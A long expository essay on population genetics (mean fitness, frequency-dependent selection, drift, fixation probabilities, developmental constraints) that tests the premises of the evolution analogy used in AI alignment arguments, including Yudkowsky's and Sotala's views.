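The second bracket matters because selection can change the environment. In a hypothetical field where a share p of the plants are tall and the rest are short, a tall plant leaves 12 − 5p offspring and a short one leaves 10 − 5p. The extra light a tall plant gets is worth two more offspring, but tall plants also shade the whole field, and the shade deepens as they spread. Tall plants always leave more offspring than short ones, so they take over. Mean fitness is p(12 − 5p) + (1 − p)(10 − 5p) = 10 − 3p, so it falls from 10 to 7 as p goes from 0 to 1.

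Fisher's theorem holds throughout. When half the plants are tall, tall plants have a fitness of 9.5 and short ones 7.5, for a mean of 8.5. One generation of selection raises the tall share to about 56 per cent. If the shade had stayed the same, mean fitness would have risen to about 8.62, an increase equal to the variance in fitness (1) divided by the mean (8.5). But the extra tall plants cast more shade, so mean fitness actually falls to about 8.32.

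Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. They disagree about what Fisher's theorem shows in such cases. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, regards the first bracket as the effect of selection itself, which always acts to increase fitness. He considers a population in which selfish individuals out-reproduce generous ones but leave everybody worse off. A biologist who assumes that individuals act to raise their own fitness will correctly predict that selfishness spreads. In Gardner's view, the models in which mean fitness falls refute only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species.

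In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch replies that the first bracket leaves out some of selection's effects. Selection caused the shade by making the tall plants common, so the loss is as much an effect of selection as the gain. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment. Birch objects that selection often cannot act without changing the environment, if "environment" includes the frequencies of other genes.

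Frank concedes that the division may look arbitrary but defends it by arguing that selection acts only on current conditions. He keeps it in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), which assigns changes in gene frequencies to selection and changes in average effects to the context. This is a reasonable way to divide the change, and it supports the claim that selection always favours the variants that currently do better. It does not imply that populations become fitter over time.

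In an extreme case that Gould and Lewontin cited in 1979, a mutation for laying twice as many eggs spreads without increasing the number of adults in the population. The population may even shrink if the surplus young attract a predator.

Mating can have a similar effect. Fisher described how a female preference for, say, long tails could reinforce itself. Long-tailed males father more offspring, their sons inherit the tails, and their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so the tail and the preference spread together. Tails can then grow well past the best length for survival, until early deaths cancel the gain in matings. Males as a whole gain no extra matings, since there are no more females than before.

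An animal with two versions of a gene normally passes each to half its offspring, but a version called a segregation distorter spreads by getting into more than half. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolving to Extinction* uses such genes to argue against the belief that evolution works for the good of a species. He describes a distorter on the male sex chromosome of some mice that makes its carriers father only sons. A normal male with ten offspring passes his male chromosome to about five of them, while a carrier passes it to all ten. The distorter keeps this advantage even as females become scarce, so a single interbreeding population could die out.

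Yudkowsky also argues that genes can spread even when they slow a population's growth or lead to its extinction. In one hypothetical case, mothers on one side of a mountain each have two sons and two daughters, while mothers on the other side have one son and three daughters. The second group will have 50 per cent more grandchildren and 125 per cent more great-grandchildren. But every child has one father, so where males are scarce, a mother of sons has more grandchildren than a mother of daughters. Genes for having sons therefore spread until parents invest equally in both sexes, and the second group loses its faster growth. In another hypothetical case, a species evolves perfect copying of DNA, which spreads because most mutations are harmful. Ten thousand years later, the species dies out because it cannot adapt to an ice age.

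Yudkowsky therefore conceded much of the biology fifteen years before *AGI Ruin*. The two texts are largely consistent, since *AGI Ruin* refers to *relative* reproductive fitness, and variants that spread by selection have higher relative fitness even when they lower the mean. The essay is harder to reconcile with his later phrase "this one thing and nothing else". The essay's examples include transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into other places in the genome. One transposon, the Alu sequence, occurs between 300,000 and a million times in human DNA, although the copying mostly causes harmful mutations. If the "one thing" is the fitness of human beings, selection also favoured something else. The phrase could instead mean the fitness of each stretch of DNA, but then the human body was never the only thing that selection was improving.

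### Selection that changes direction

The plants at least keep getting taller, but in other cases selection reverses direction. Dark peppered moths were rare in England until factory soot blackened the trees and walls where the moths rested, and birds began to catch more of the pale ones. When the air became cleaner, the pale form recovered. Suppose the dark variant has a fitness of 4 and the pale one 3 during twenty generations of soot, and these values switch for twenty generations of clean air. The two variants finish in exactly the proportions they started in, although selection was strong in all forty generations.

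When conditions change, which variant is fitter can also depend on whether a biologist averages single generations or follows lineages over several. A variant that leaves 3 offspring in every generation has lower average fitness than one that alternates between 1 and 6, which averages 3.5. But over two generations, the steady variant multiplies by 9 and the alternating one by only 6. Fisher thought such fluctuations in fitness were common. Frank quotes a 1950 paper in which Fisher and the geneticist E. B. Ford reported that gene frequencies in a wild population changed more from year to year than chance could reasonably explain, and attributed the excess to varying selection.

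In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) found a lineage in which successive fitness gains did not add up. They grew yeast for 1,000 generations and froze samples along the way, so that they could later compete ancestors against their descendants. In one population, yeast from generation 335 was 3.8 per cent fitter than the original strain, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2 per cent fitter than yeast from generation 335. Adding these gains would make the generation-1,000 yeast about 5 per cent fitter than the original. But it often lost to the original in direct competition, and could win only if it started above a certain share of the mixture.

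The original yeast carried a virus that produces a toxin and makes its host immune to that toxin. By generation 335 this lineage had stopped producing the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it had also lost the immunity. These losses mattered only when the researchers brought back the ancestor, which still made the toxin. Once they removed the virus from the ancestor, the latest yeast was 4.3 per cent fitter than the ancestor, whatever share of the mixed population it started with.

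Losing the toxin did not make the yeast fitter. When Buskirk and colleagues put the virus from generation 335 into the original strain, the host's fitness did not change significantly. The yeast's fitness gains came from mutations in its own genes, and the altered viruses appear to have spread by competing with other viruses inside the cells. By the end of the experiment, about half of the 142 populations tested had lost some or all of their killing ability, and around 10 per cent had lost both the toxin and the immunity.

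Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, compare the result to a game of rock-paper-scissors. A population of rocks could evolve into paper and the paper into scissors, each fitter than what it replaced, but the scissors would lose to the original rocks. They doubt that the effect requires a virus, since such circular contests are common within and between species. Buskirk and colleagues traced the full sequence in only one population, so their experiment does not show how often it happens in nature. But one case is enough to show that each type in a lineage can be fitter than the one it replaced without the last being fitter than the first.

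### The search for something that selection maximizes

Even if mean fitness can fall, selection might maximize something else. Birch sorts the candidates by whether the fitness belongs to the population or to each organism, and by whether the claim is about where evolution stops or which way it moves. Some of these claims can be true and others false in the same case, as the sickle-cell gene shows. In places with malaria, people with one copy of this variant are protected, people with no copies are vulnerable, and people with two copies have a serious anaemia. Random mating keeps producing all three types, so the population settles at a mixture in which many people lack the best combination.

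| Case | Is mean fitness highest where evolution stops? | Does every organism have its best available trait there? |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes with constant fitness 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Tall and short plants | No, it is at its lowest | Yes, given that the others are tall |
| Sickle-cell gene, simplest model | Yes, among the mixtures that random mating allows | No |

Natural selection increases mean fitness, and the stable stopping points are peaks, if fitness depends on one gene, mating is random, each genotype's fitness is constant and selection acts only through survival. The Australian statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that this result can fail when fitness depends on two genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists Moran's three findings: allele frequencies alone do not determine mean fitness, a population can come to rest away from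 a peak or any other level point of mean fitness, and mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose organisms carry one copy each of two genes, with variants A or a and B or b. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 4, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 2. The population starts as half AB and half ab, so its mean fitness is 4. The organisms mate at random, and each offspring inherits each gene independently, with an equal chance of getting it from either parent. A quarter of the offspring now have a bad combination, and mean fitness falls to 3.5. Yet A, a, B and b are each as common as before, so the population is still at the same point on Wright's landscape, even though its mean fitness is lower.

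In this example the fall in mean fitness comes entirely from the shuffling of genes, so a defender of maximization could say that selection didn't cause it. Birch answers that mean fitness also falls in models where only selection changes gene frequencies. Selection depends on whether an allele's current carriers do better than non-carriers, not on how the allele will fare in the combinations that mating produces next. In the chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, Okasha adds that even when a population climbs toward higher mean fitness, it does not usually take the steepest route. He thinks this makes it misleading to compare selection to a choice made with a goal in mind.

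Many biologists accept all this but think individual organisms may still maximize something. Because organisms often sacrifice their own reproduction for relatives, the quantity usually proposed is Hamilton's inclusive fitness. It adds the individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to its own reproduction, and subtracts whatever part of its own success is due to the actions of others. Selection favours helping if r × B is greater than C, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper. For example, full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours a bird giving up one chick if this lets a full sibling raise three more, since half of three is more than one. Gardner values this measure because an individual's inclusive fitness depends only on what that individual does,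 so the individual could in principle maximize it.

The calculation is simplest when effects add up, so that one bird's help is worth the same whatever other birds do. If two birds must act together to drive off a predator, there is no single amount to credit to each. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, grant that other quantities, such as number of offspring, predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models, but defend inclusive fitness as useful to people who study social behaviour. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026) answers recent papers by Fromhage and colleagues, who argue that the measure fails to predict how organisms behave and cannot explain sterile workers in termites. The reply, like the 2019 paper, describes fitness maximization as an approximation.

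Alan Grafen's project, known as formal Darwinism, tries to put this approximation on a firm mathematical footing. Grafen takes an equation for how selection changes gene frequencies and connects it to the mathematics that economists use for a person choosing the best of several options. He asks whether any possible heritable score would change under selection, which he calls scope for selection, and whether selection would favour any of the available traits if it appeared, which he calls potential for positive selection. He then proves four links:

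1. If every individual has the best available trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all fall short of the best equally, there is potential but no scope.
3. If they differ in fitness, there is scope, and each gene changes in frequency according to how closely it goes with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best available trait.

The original 2002 proofs assume that there is no mutation, that each gene has a fair chance of reaching the offspring, that all individuals face the same problem with the same options, and that fitness depends neither on social interactions nor on how common each trait is (frequency dependence). Grafen later allowed for social interactions by replacing individual fitness with inclusive fitness, but frequency dependence has been harder to accommodate.

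Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they amount to maximization, because a population with neither scope nor potential can still change. If every individual carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene, all have the best trait, so there is neither scope nor potential. Yet in the next generation, on average, a quarter have two copies and a quarter have none. Conversely, the ordinary mixture of the three types is stable even though both scope and potential remain. The links also do not establish whether a population will ever approach the best trait, since they hold equally well in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, where each successful trait is soon beaten by another. Grafen himself has pointed out the sickle-cell problem, and he wrote in 2008 that the links do not directly state when to expect optimal individuals.

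Like Parker and Maynard Smith, Peter Hammerstein thought that new mutations eventually overcome genetic obstacles. In his "streetcar theory", a population may stop for a while at a poor solution, as a streetcar stops along its line, before a mutation moves it on. For instance, a mutation might one day protect against malaria, as the sickle-cell gene does, without causing anaemia. At the final stop, each organism does as well as it can given what the others do. Like Parker and Maynard Smith's version, the theory depends on suitable mutations and a stable environment, and no theorem can guarantee either.

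The endpoint of selection is also different from a fitness peak. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (2021), by Levin and Grafen, recommends understanding maximization as the success of a rare mutant against whatever strategy is already common. In a field of short plants, a rare tall one leaves 12 offspring while its neighbours leave 10 each. In a field of tall plants, a rare short one leaves 5 while its neighbours leave 7 each. Tallness is therefore stable, but the test for stability only compares plants within one field, so it does not show that any total rose as tallness spread. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar argued in a 2014 paper on Grafen's project that when fitness depends on frequencies, it is implausible that selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness.

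Okasha similarly concludes that theory does not justify the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, according to Wilson's review of his 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Anyone who holds that organisms are well adapted must therefore defend that view with evidence about organisms. Birch suggests doing this by reasoning backwards. If a trait turns out to be close to the best available, the unusual conditions that allow maximization were probably present while it evolved, and biologists can look for signs of them. In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), he writes that steady improvement depends on conditions including a stable environment, weak drift and a suitable genetic basis for the trait.

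So the evolution argument's premise about optimization needs separate support for each motive. Avoiding injury probably helped human ancestors in nearly every environment, whatever their neighbours did, so selection could improve that motive over a long period. But the best level of generosity or aggression depends on how generous or aggressive other people are, so selection may have shaped those motives just as strongly without bringing them closer to a fixed optimum.

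### Fitness as a measure

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI alignment, makes a more radical objection to the premise. He argues that evolution selects for traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours them.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. One gene controls colour, and a population of 100 moths contains 36 with two pale alleles, 48 with one pale and one dark, and 16 with two dark alleles. The breeder mates all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the 120 pale alleles leave 5,400 copies and the 80 dark alleles leave 2,600. The pale allele's fitness is therefore 45 copies per allele and the dark allele's is 32.5, and the pale allele's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. Mean fitness will also rise if the breeder keeps to the same rule, because more moths will be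 pale enough to breed.

The breeder wants pale moths, so it would be strange to say that the breeder is optimizing them for fitness. The fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder's choices favour the pale allele. Sotala points out that the equations are the same if birds do the choosing. In his view, selection favoured dark colour in sooty towns and pale colour in clean ones, and calling both "optimizing for fitness" wrongly suggests that selection had a fixed target.

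A reader of Sotala's essay replied that the two cases differ in what causes what. The breeder starts with a preference for a colour and chooses who reproduces accordingly. With the birds, a colour spreads because moths of that colour survive and reproduce better, and if soot makes a different colour safer, that colour spreads instead. The criterion is always to reproduce more than rivals, and only the tactics change. The reader compared this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that trained against versions of itself. A tactic that wins early in training may stop working once opponents learn to counter it, but the objective is still to win.

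Sotala responded that AlphaGo's training consistently rewards one kind of result, holding more territory on the board. Natural selection can favour opposite results at different times. For example, bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill their competitors. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and later making the antidote does too. When no bacteria have the antidote any longer, making the toxin is an advantage again.

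The reply is right that the criterion is more than a record of which variants happened to spread. Fitness is *expected* success, so a biologist who knows about soot and birds can predict which moths will do better before counting any offspring. Sotala is right that the criterion does not describe any particular kind of moth. It ranks the variants present at one time and place, and the ranking can reverse when the surroundings or the rivals change. The criterion can stay fixed in all the cases where mean fitness falls or selection cycles through the same variants.

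This leaves the evolution argument with two possible standards for judging humans. If selection's target was to out-reproduce one's rivals, people who don't aim to do this have departed from it. If the targets were particular traits, such as enjoying sex and caring for children, most people still have them, and Sotala takes this as a sign that humans have largely kept the goals selection gave them.

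## Genetic drift and the limits of selection's precision

The models of maximization mostly assume that each variant leaves exactly its expected number of offspring. Real animals have more or fewer by luck, which causes genetic drift, the first of Gould and Lewontin's five alternatives to adaptation. Drift limits how precise selection can be, so it bears on Yudkowsky's phrase "optimized very strictly".

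### Drift as sampling error

In the chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), the evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch compares drift to flipping coins. A hundred tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly fifty heads. Each generation likewise receives a limited sample of its parents' gene copies, which seldom matches the parents' proportions. Humans have two copies of most genes, so N people have 2N copies. If a variant makes up a share p of the parents' copies, its share among the children has a variance of p(1 − p)/2N. A variant at 50 per cent typically moves by about 0.35 percentage points in one generation of 10,000 people, and by about 3.5 points in one generation of 100. Drift does not tend to restore earlier frequencies, so these changes accumulate until the variant disappears or reaches fixation, meaning that every copy in the population is of that kind.

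New mutations are especially vulnerable to drift because each begins as a single copy. Lynch calculates that a mutation with no effect on fitness has about a 37 per cent chance of being lost in the first generation. An advantage of 10 per cent, far larger than biologists usually find in nature, lowers that chance only to 33 per cent.

Most populations drift faster than one would expect from their headcount. A few parents may produce most of the children, or one sex may be scarce. A variant may also disappear because it sits beside a harmful mutation on the same chromosome. Temporary crashes greatly increase drift. A population that numbers 10,000 for nine generations and 100 for one drifts about as much over that time as a steady population of 920. Biologists therefore use the effective population size. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* (de Manuel, Przeworski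 and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the size of a model population that would drift as much as the real one.

Geneticists can estimate effective population size from DNA. Mutation adds differences between people and drift removes them. When the two balance, the share of neutral sites at which two copies of the genome differ is about 4Nu, where N is the effective size and u is the mutation rate per site per generation. Two human copies differ at roughly 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of sites, and u is about 1.3 in 100 million, which gives a long-term effective size of 10,000 to 20,000. *A phylogenetic estimate of canine retrotransposition rates based on genome assembly comparisons*, a study of mobile DNA in dogs, uses the same range for its comparison with humans. An older estimate of the mutation rate, 2.5 in 100 million, would roughly halve the effective size. These figures are far below today's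 population of more than eight billion because they reflect something like the last 30,000 generations, and people were few in nearly all of them.

### The chance that a mutation spreads

In the 1950s Gustave Malécot and the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the probability that a new mutation reaches fixation. If one copy changes fitness by s, two copies change it by 2s, and the effective and actual population sizes are both N, the probability is

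(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

For N = 10,000 the formula gives these results:

| Effect of one copy on fitness (s) | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 1.98 per cent | about 400 times |
| +0.0001 | 0.020 per cent | 4.1 times |
| +0.00001 | 0.0061 per cent | 1.2 times |
| 0 | 0.0050 per cent | 1 |
| −0.00001 | 0.0041 per cent | 0.8 times |
| −0.0001 | 0.00037 per cent | 0.07 times |
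| −0.001 | about 1 in 10^20 | practically never |

Chance eliminates about 98 per cent of new mutations that carry a 1 per cent advantage. Most of these losses happen early. If such a variant reaches even 1 per cent of the population's gene copies, its chance of fixation rises to about 98 per cent.

With an effect of 1 in 100,000, helpful and harmful mutations are almost equally likely to spread. Selection still favours the helpful ones, but chance determines most outcomes. The shift from selection to chance is gradual and centres on effects of about 1/(4N), or 1 in 40,000 here. Biologists call mutations with much smaller effects effectively neutral. The same mutation can be effectively neutral in humans but not in bacteria, whose effective population sizes often exceed 100 million.

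Kimura based his neutral theory of molecular evolution, published in 1968, on this kind of reasoning. The theory holds that selection has little or no role in determining most of the variation in DNA and protein sequences. A neutral mutation starts as one of 2N copies, all equally likely to be the ancestor of every later copy, so its chance of fixation is 1/(2N). If the mutation rate at each site is u, 2Nu new mutations arise there per generation. The long-run rate of change is therefore 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u, the same as the mutation rate. A larger population produces more neutral mutations, but each is less likely to spread, so population size does not affect the rate. The theory has been controversial since it was published. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Gillespie is among those who think that molecular features rarely, if ever, evolve without any influence from selection.

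### How much of the human genome selection maintains

Biologists can estimate how much of the genome selection preserves by comparing species. Where mutations are harmful, selection removes them, so the DNA changes more slowly than neutral DNA. Biologists call this DNA constrained. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) put their estimate in their title, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes a later comparison of 240 mammals that raised the estimate to at least 332 million DNA letters, which is 10.7 or 11.6 per cent of the genome, depending on which stretches of DNA go into the total.

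A comparison across mammals can miss sites that began to matter only recently. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at variation among living people. It estimates that mutations are harmful at about 7 to 9 per cent of the noncoding genome, the part that does not specify proteins. Around four fifths of those harmful mutations reduce fitness by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and chance outweighs selection for the weakest of them in a population of human size.

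These estimates are somewhat uncertain. *Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?* (Barroso and Ragsdale, 2026) reports lower predicted mutation rates in conserved noncoding DNA, so some sites may look constrained only because they seldom mutate. Even so, the estimates all indicate that selection does little to preserve the exact sequence of roughly nine tenths of the human genome. The remaining tenth contains about 300 million letters, which is ample room for the genes behind hunger or fear.

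### The drift barrier

Lynch argues that drift also limits how far selection can improve a trait. Selection improves the trait until the next improvement would raise fitness too little to overcome drift, a point he calls the drift barrier. His main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection generally favours more accurate copying of DNA. But as copying improves, each further gain prevents fewer harmful mutations, and in a small population, variants that make copying slightly worse can spread by chance.

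The hypothesis predicts higher mutation rates in species with smaller effective populations. Lynch reports this pattern across living things, from about 1 mutation per 100 billion sites per generation in some single-celled organisms to about 1 per 100 million in some mammals. Physical limits on copying do not seem to explain the high rate in humans. The human cells that lead to eggs and sperm copy DNA almost as accurately per division as the best single-celled organisms do, but a human generation spans many divisions.

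Other biologists doubt that the barrier explains all of this. De Manuel and colleagues point out that mutation rates per generation differ only about tenfold across animals, and they find it unclear whether drift explains the differences among mammals. More accurate copying may instead have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* poses a harder problem for Lynch because it places the observed mutation rate well above the estimated barrier in every species examined, and more than 3,000 times above it in baker's yeast. If those estimates are right, something other than drift stopped selection from lowering the rate. Under the fixation formula, some improvements must be too small for selection to secure, but showing that a particular trait has reached that limit requires separate evidence.

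### Fitness against the number of genotypes

The table implies that a helpful mutation with an effect of 1 in 100,000 is about 1.5 times as likely to fix as the mutation that reverses it. If both occur equally often, a population will have the better variant for about 60 per cent of a very long period. If the harmful mutation occurs twice as often as the helpful one, that share falls to about 43 per cent. As Lynch stresses in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), the most common form of a trait need not be the best one, even under constant selection.

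Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, extended this reasoning to any number of genotypes. In their models, mutations are so rare that the population is nearly always uniform and jumps from one genotype to another. If mutation has no bias, the long-run probability of finding the population at a genotype is proportional to that genotype's fitness raised to a power of about 2N. Many genotypes may produce the same trait, so the probability of finding a trait is proportional to

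(number of genotypes that produce it) × (fitness)^(2N).

Suppose only one genotype produces the best version of an enzyme, while 1,000 genotypes produce a version that lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent. With N = 10,000, the fitness term favours the best version by a factor of nearly 500 million, which easily outweighs the inferior version's 1,000-to-1 advantage in number of genotypes. With N = 1,000, the same fitness difference favours the best version by a factor of only about 7, so the population has the inferior enzyme more than 99 per cent of the time.

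Taking logarithms and dividing by 2N gives the logarithm of fitness plus 1/(2N) times the logarithm of the number of genotypes. Biologists call this sum free fitness, after free energy in physics, which combines energy and entropy in a similar way. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), which credits the idea to earlier work by Iwasa, states that a finite population at equilibrium maximizes free fitness instead of fitness.

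A mathematical result partly supports the idea that evolution with drift still has an objective, though a slightly different one. According to *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013), free fitness grows in any evolutionary process that has an equilibrium and in which the fitness of each genotype stays constant over time. Those conditions exclude many of the cases that already caused trouble for maximization, such as soot that comes and goes or yeast whose success depends on a rival's toxin. *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021) also objects that population size alone does not set the weights in nature, because environmental change adds randomness of its own.

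Even where the conditions hold, free fitness is better understood as a statistical description. A gas fills a room because far more arrangements of its molecules are spread out than bunched in a corner, and no goal is needed to explain this. Similarly, a trait that many genotypes produce is more likely to evolve because there are more ways to arrive at it, though their number gives it no reproductive advantage. Free fitness also describes a probability distribution over many possible populations. Any single population keeps wandering, and Sella and Hirsh found that at the steady state harmful replacements are as frequent as helpful ones. The part of free fitness that resembles a training objective is the fitness term, which is already present in models without drift.

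### Why visible traits can still be adaptations

Adaptationists can accept nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many of them concede that selection has little influence on important aspects of DNA and protein evolution. Their claim is about traits such as leg length or the timing of mating. A change in the body may affect whether an animal survives the winter, even though a change of one DNA letter may not alter the body at all.

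Selection on a visible trait can also be strong when selection on each gene behind it is weak. Suppose thousands of variants each affect height slightly, and taller people have more children. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) uses a standard equation in which the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the difference between the average of those who reproduce and that of the whole population, multiplied by the trait's heritability. If the people who reproduce are on average 1 centimetre taller than the whole population and the heritability is one half, their children will average half a centimetre taller than that population, and no single variant needs to change much in frequency for this to happen.

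Lynch himself accepts that selection often brings traits close to an adaptive peak. He disagrees with biologists who assume that a trait sits exactly on the peak, or that every difference between species reflects a difference in what selection favoured. The selectionist reply therefore succeeds against anyone who infers from neutral DNA that human motives are accidents, but it does not show that those motives are finely tuned.

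### Motives, accidents and costs

The size of this imprecision matters for the evolution argument. In a population of 10,000, chance outweighs selection when a variant changes the number of surviving children by less than about one in 40,000. A couple who use contraception to have two children instead of four cut that number by half, a change 20,000 times as large. Imprecise selection in the past cannot by itself account for so large a gap, and a change in conditions is a much better explanation.

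Drift could still have influenced which motives people brought into the new conditions. If two motives served human ancestors almost equally well, selection would have had little effect on which one spread, even if the two lead to very different family sizes today. Sella and Hirsh's result suggests that the population would usually end up with the motive that more genotypes produce. This is a more precise version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that genes for a sweet tooth were easier to find than genes for wanting nutrition.

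The same mathematics limits that claim. Suppose a million times as many genotypes produce a proxy motive as produce a desire for descendants. With N = 10,000, the desire for descendants would still predominate in the long run if it raised reproduction by as little as 0.07 per cent. So either the proxies raised reproduction nearly as much in ancestral conditions, or human evolution was far too short to reach the equilibrium that the model describes. The second possibility is very plausible for something as complicated as a brain, but it depends on which variants arose and when, and a model of drift cannot determine that.

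Some human traits may also have spread by drift alone. If a genetic variant made people slightly fond of the smell of rain and did not affect how many children they had, it could have become universal by chance. Such a fondness, like a love of music that selection never favoured, was never a proxy for fitness, so it is not evidence about whether training an AI system towards a target produces a different goal.

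*Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on what natural selection can teach about AI, warns that complexity in an organism need not solve any problem, because selection doesn't act on many small differences. That is a fair warning about complexity that barely affects fitness, such as spare copies of a gene, but hunger and parental care demand much more of an animal. Caring for a child takes years of food and effort, and searching for food can get an animal killed. By Kimura's formula, a mutation whose single copy lowers fitness by just 0.1 per cent has about 1 chance in 10^20 of fixing among 10,000 people. If parental care had brought no reproductive benefit, the food and effort it takes would have kept it from spreading.

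Drift would also fail to maintain these motives. Hunger requires the gut, hormones and brain to work together, and mutations that damage this system keep arising. Without selection against them, these mutations would accumulate like any other neutral change until the system stopped working. People still get hungry, which is good evidence that selection favoured hunger for its effects, no matter how much the rest of the genome drifted.

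## Constraints on the variants that selection can choose among

A desire for descendants could spread among human ancestors only if mutations first produced it. Selection and drift change how common existing variants are, but neither creates new ones. If all the moths in a sooty town are pale, for example, selection cannot make dark moths common until a mutation produces one.

Biologists use the term "constraints" for limits on the supply of variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1985 definition by John Maynard Smith and colleagues, under which a constraint is developmental if the way organisms develop makes some phenotypes more likely to appear than others, or limits how much phenotypes can vary. A phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour. Adult centipedes, for example, have from 15 to 191 pairs of legs depending on the species, and the number is almost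 always odd. Even if 20 pairs would suit some species best, there would be almost no centipedes with 20 pairs for selection to favour.

Historical constraints come from an organism's ancestry. In vertebrate eyes, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have the fibres behind those cells. No small mutation turns a vertebrate retina around. Genetic constraints come from how genes affect traits and pass to offspring. For example, parents who each have one copy of the sickle-cell gene cannot reliably have children who also have one copy.

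According to *From developmental constraint to evolvability*, biologists in the 1980s who wanted to show that embryos matter to evolution focused on the idea of developmental constraint. Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, objects that "constraint" and "bias" misrepresent development. The words suggest, he argues, that variation would be unlimited and uniform if development did not interfere, whereas without development an animal would have no form to vary.

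### When traits change together

Constraints need not be absolute. Often the variants that selection favours exist, but they come with something else. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for this situation, which extends the rule for a single trait such as height to several traits at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, lists how much relative fitness rises per unit increase in each trait when the other traits stay the same. The matrix G contains the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits. A covariance is positive if genes that increase one trait tend to increase the other.

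Imagine a jumping rodent that would benefit from longer hind legs and shorter front legs. Both lengths have a genetic variance of 1, and because many genes lengthen all four legs, their covariance is 0.9. The selection gradient is +1 for the hind legs and −0.5 for the front legs. The changes are then:

- hind legs: (1 × 1) + (0.9 × −0.5) = +0.55
- front legs: (0.9 × 1) + (1 × −0.5) = +0.40

The front legs get longer even though selection opposes it, because the genes that spread by lengthening the hind legs also lengthen the front legs. Selection favours a bigger difference between the two pairs, but the difference grows by only 0.15. Gould and Lewontin offered the same kind of explanation for the small front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, but with a negative covariance, in which growth changes that enlarged the hind legs would have shrunk the front ones.

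Selection still raises fitness in this example. The longer hind legs add 0.55 and the longer front legs subtract 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, for a net gain of 0.35. As the hind legs approach their best length, selection on them weakens, and the front legs start to shrink. As long as the covariance is below 1, the traits stop changing only when both gradients are zero, so the population can eventually reach the best lengths for both. An adaptationist can fairly say that the covariance has only made the population's path to those lengths slower and less direct.

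With a covariance of 1, the two lengths always change by the same amount. The population then stops evolving at a compromise, where the advantage of longer hind legs equals the disadvantage of longer front legs. Real cases can fall anywhere between these extremes. G changes as genes spread, so the equation is most reliable over a few generations. If the same genes affect two human motives, selection on one may also change the other.

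### Simple forms arise more often

The equation starts from variation that a population already has. The physicist Ard Louis and his collaborators study how often new forms arise. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) begins with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing at random is as likely to type "01" 500 times in a row as any other sequence of 1,000 characters. But if a computer runs what the monkey types, the monkey can produce the same output by typing a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times. Random typing in a programming language therefore produces patterned outputs far more often than patternless ones.

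Genes resemble the program in this comparison, because development turns them into a body. Johnston and colleagues use a formula that limits the probability P that random genes produce a form p:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

K(p) is approximately the length of the shortest description of the form, and a and b are constants for the system in question. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. The formula gives only an upper limit, but forms that turn up in random sampling tend to have probabilities close to it.

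Johnston and colleagues tested the idea in a simple model of protein assembly, in which a genome specifies the edges of square tiles and matching edges stick together. They gave all 13,079,255 shapes made of 16 tiles the same maximum fitness. The 17 most symmetric shapes are just over a millionth of the total, yet they made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. A symmetric shape uses the same few kinds of tile repeatedly, so fewer parts of the genome have to be exactly right, and many more genomes produce it than an asymmetric one.

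Real molecules show similar patterns. Protein complexes with six parts are much more symmetric than the full set of possible ones. RNA strands 30 letters long can fold into about 3 million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them. Among those, the shapes that random sequences fold into more often also tend to appear more often in the database (correlation 0.71).

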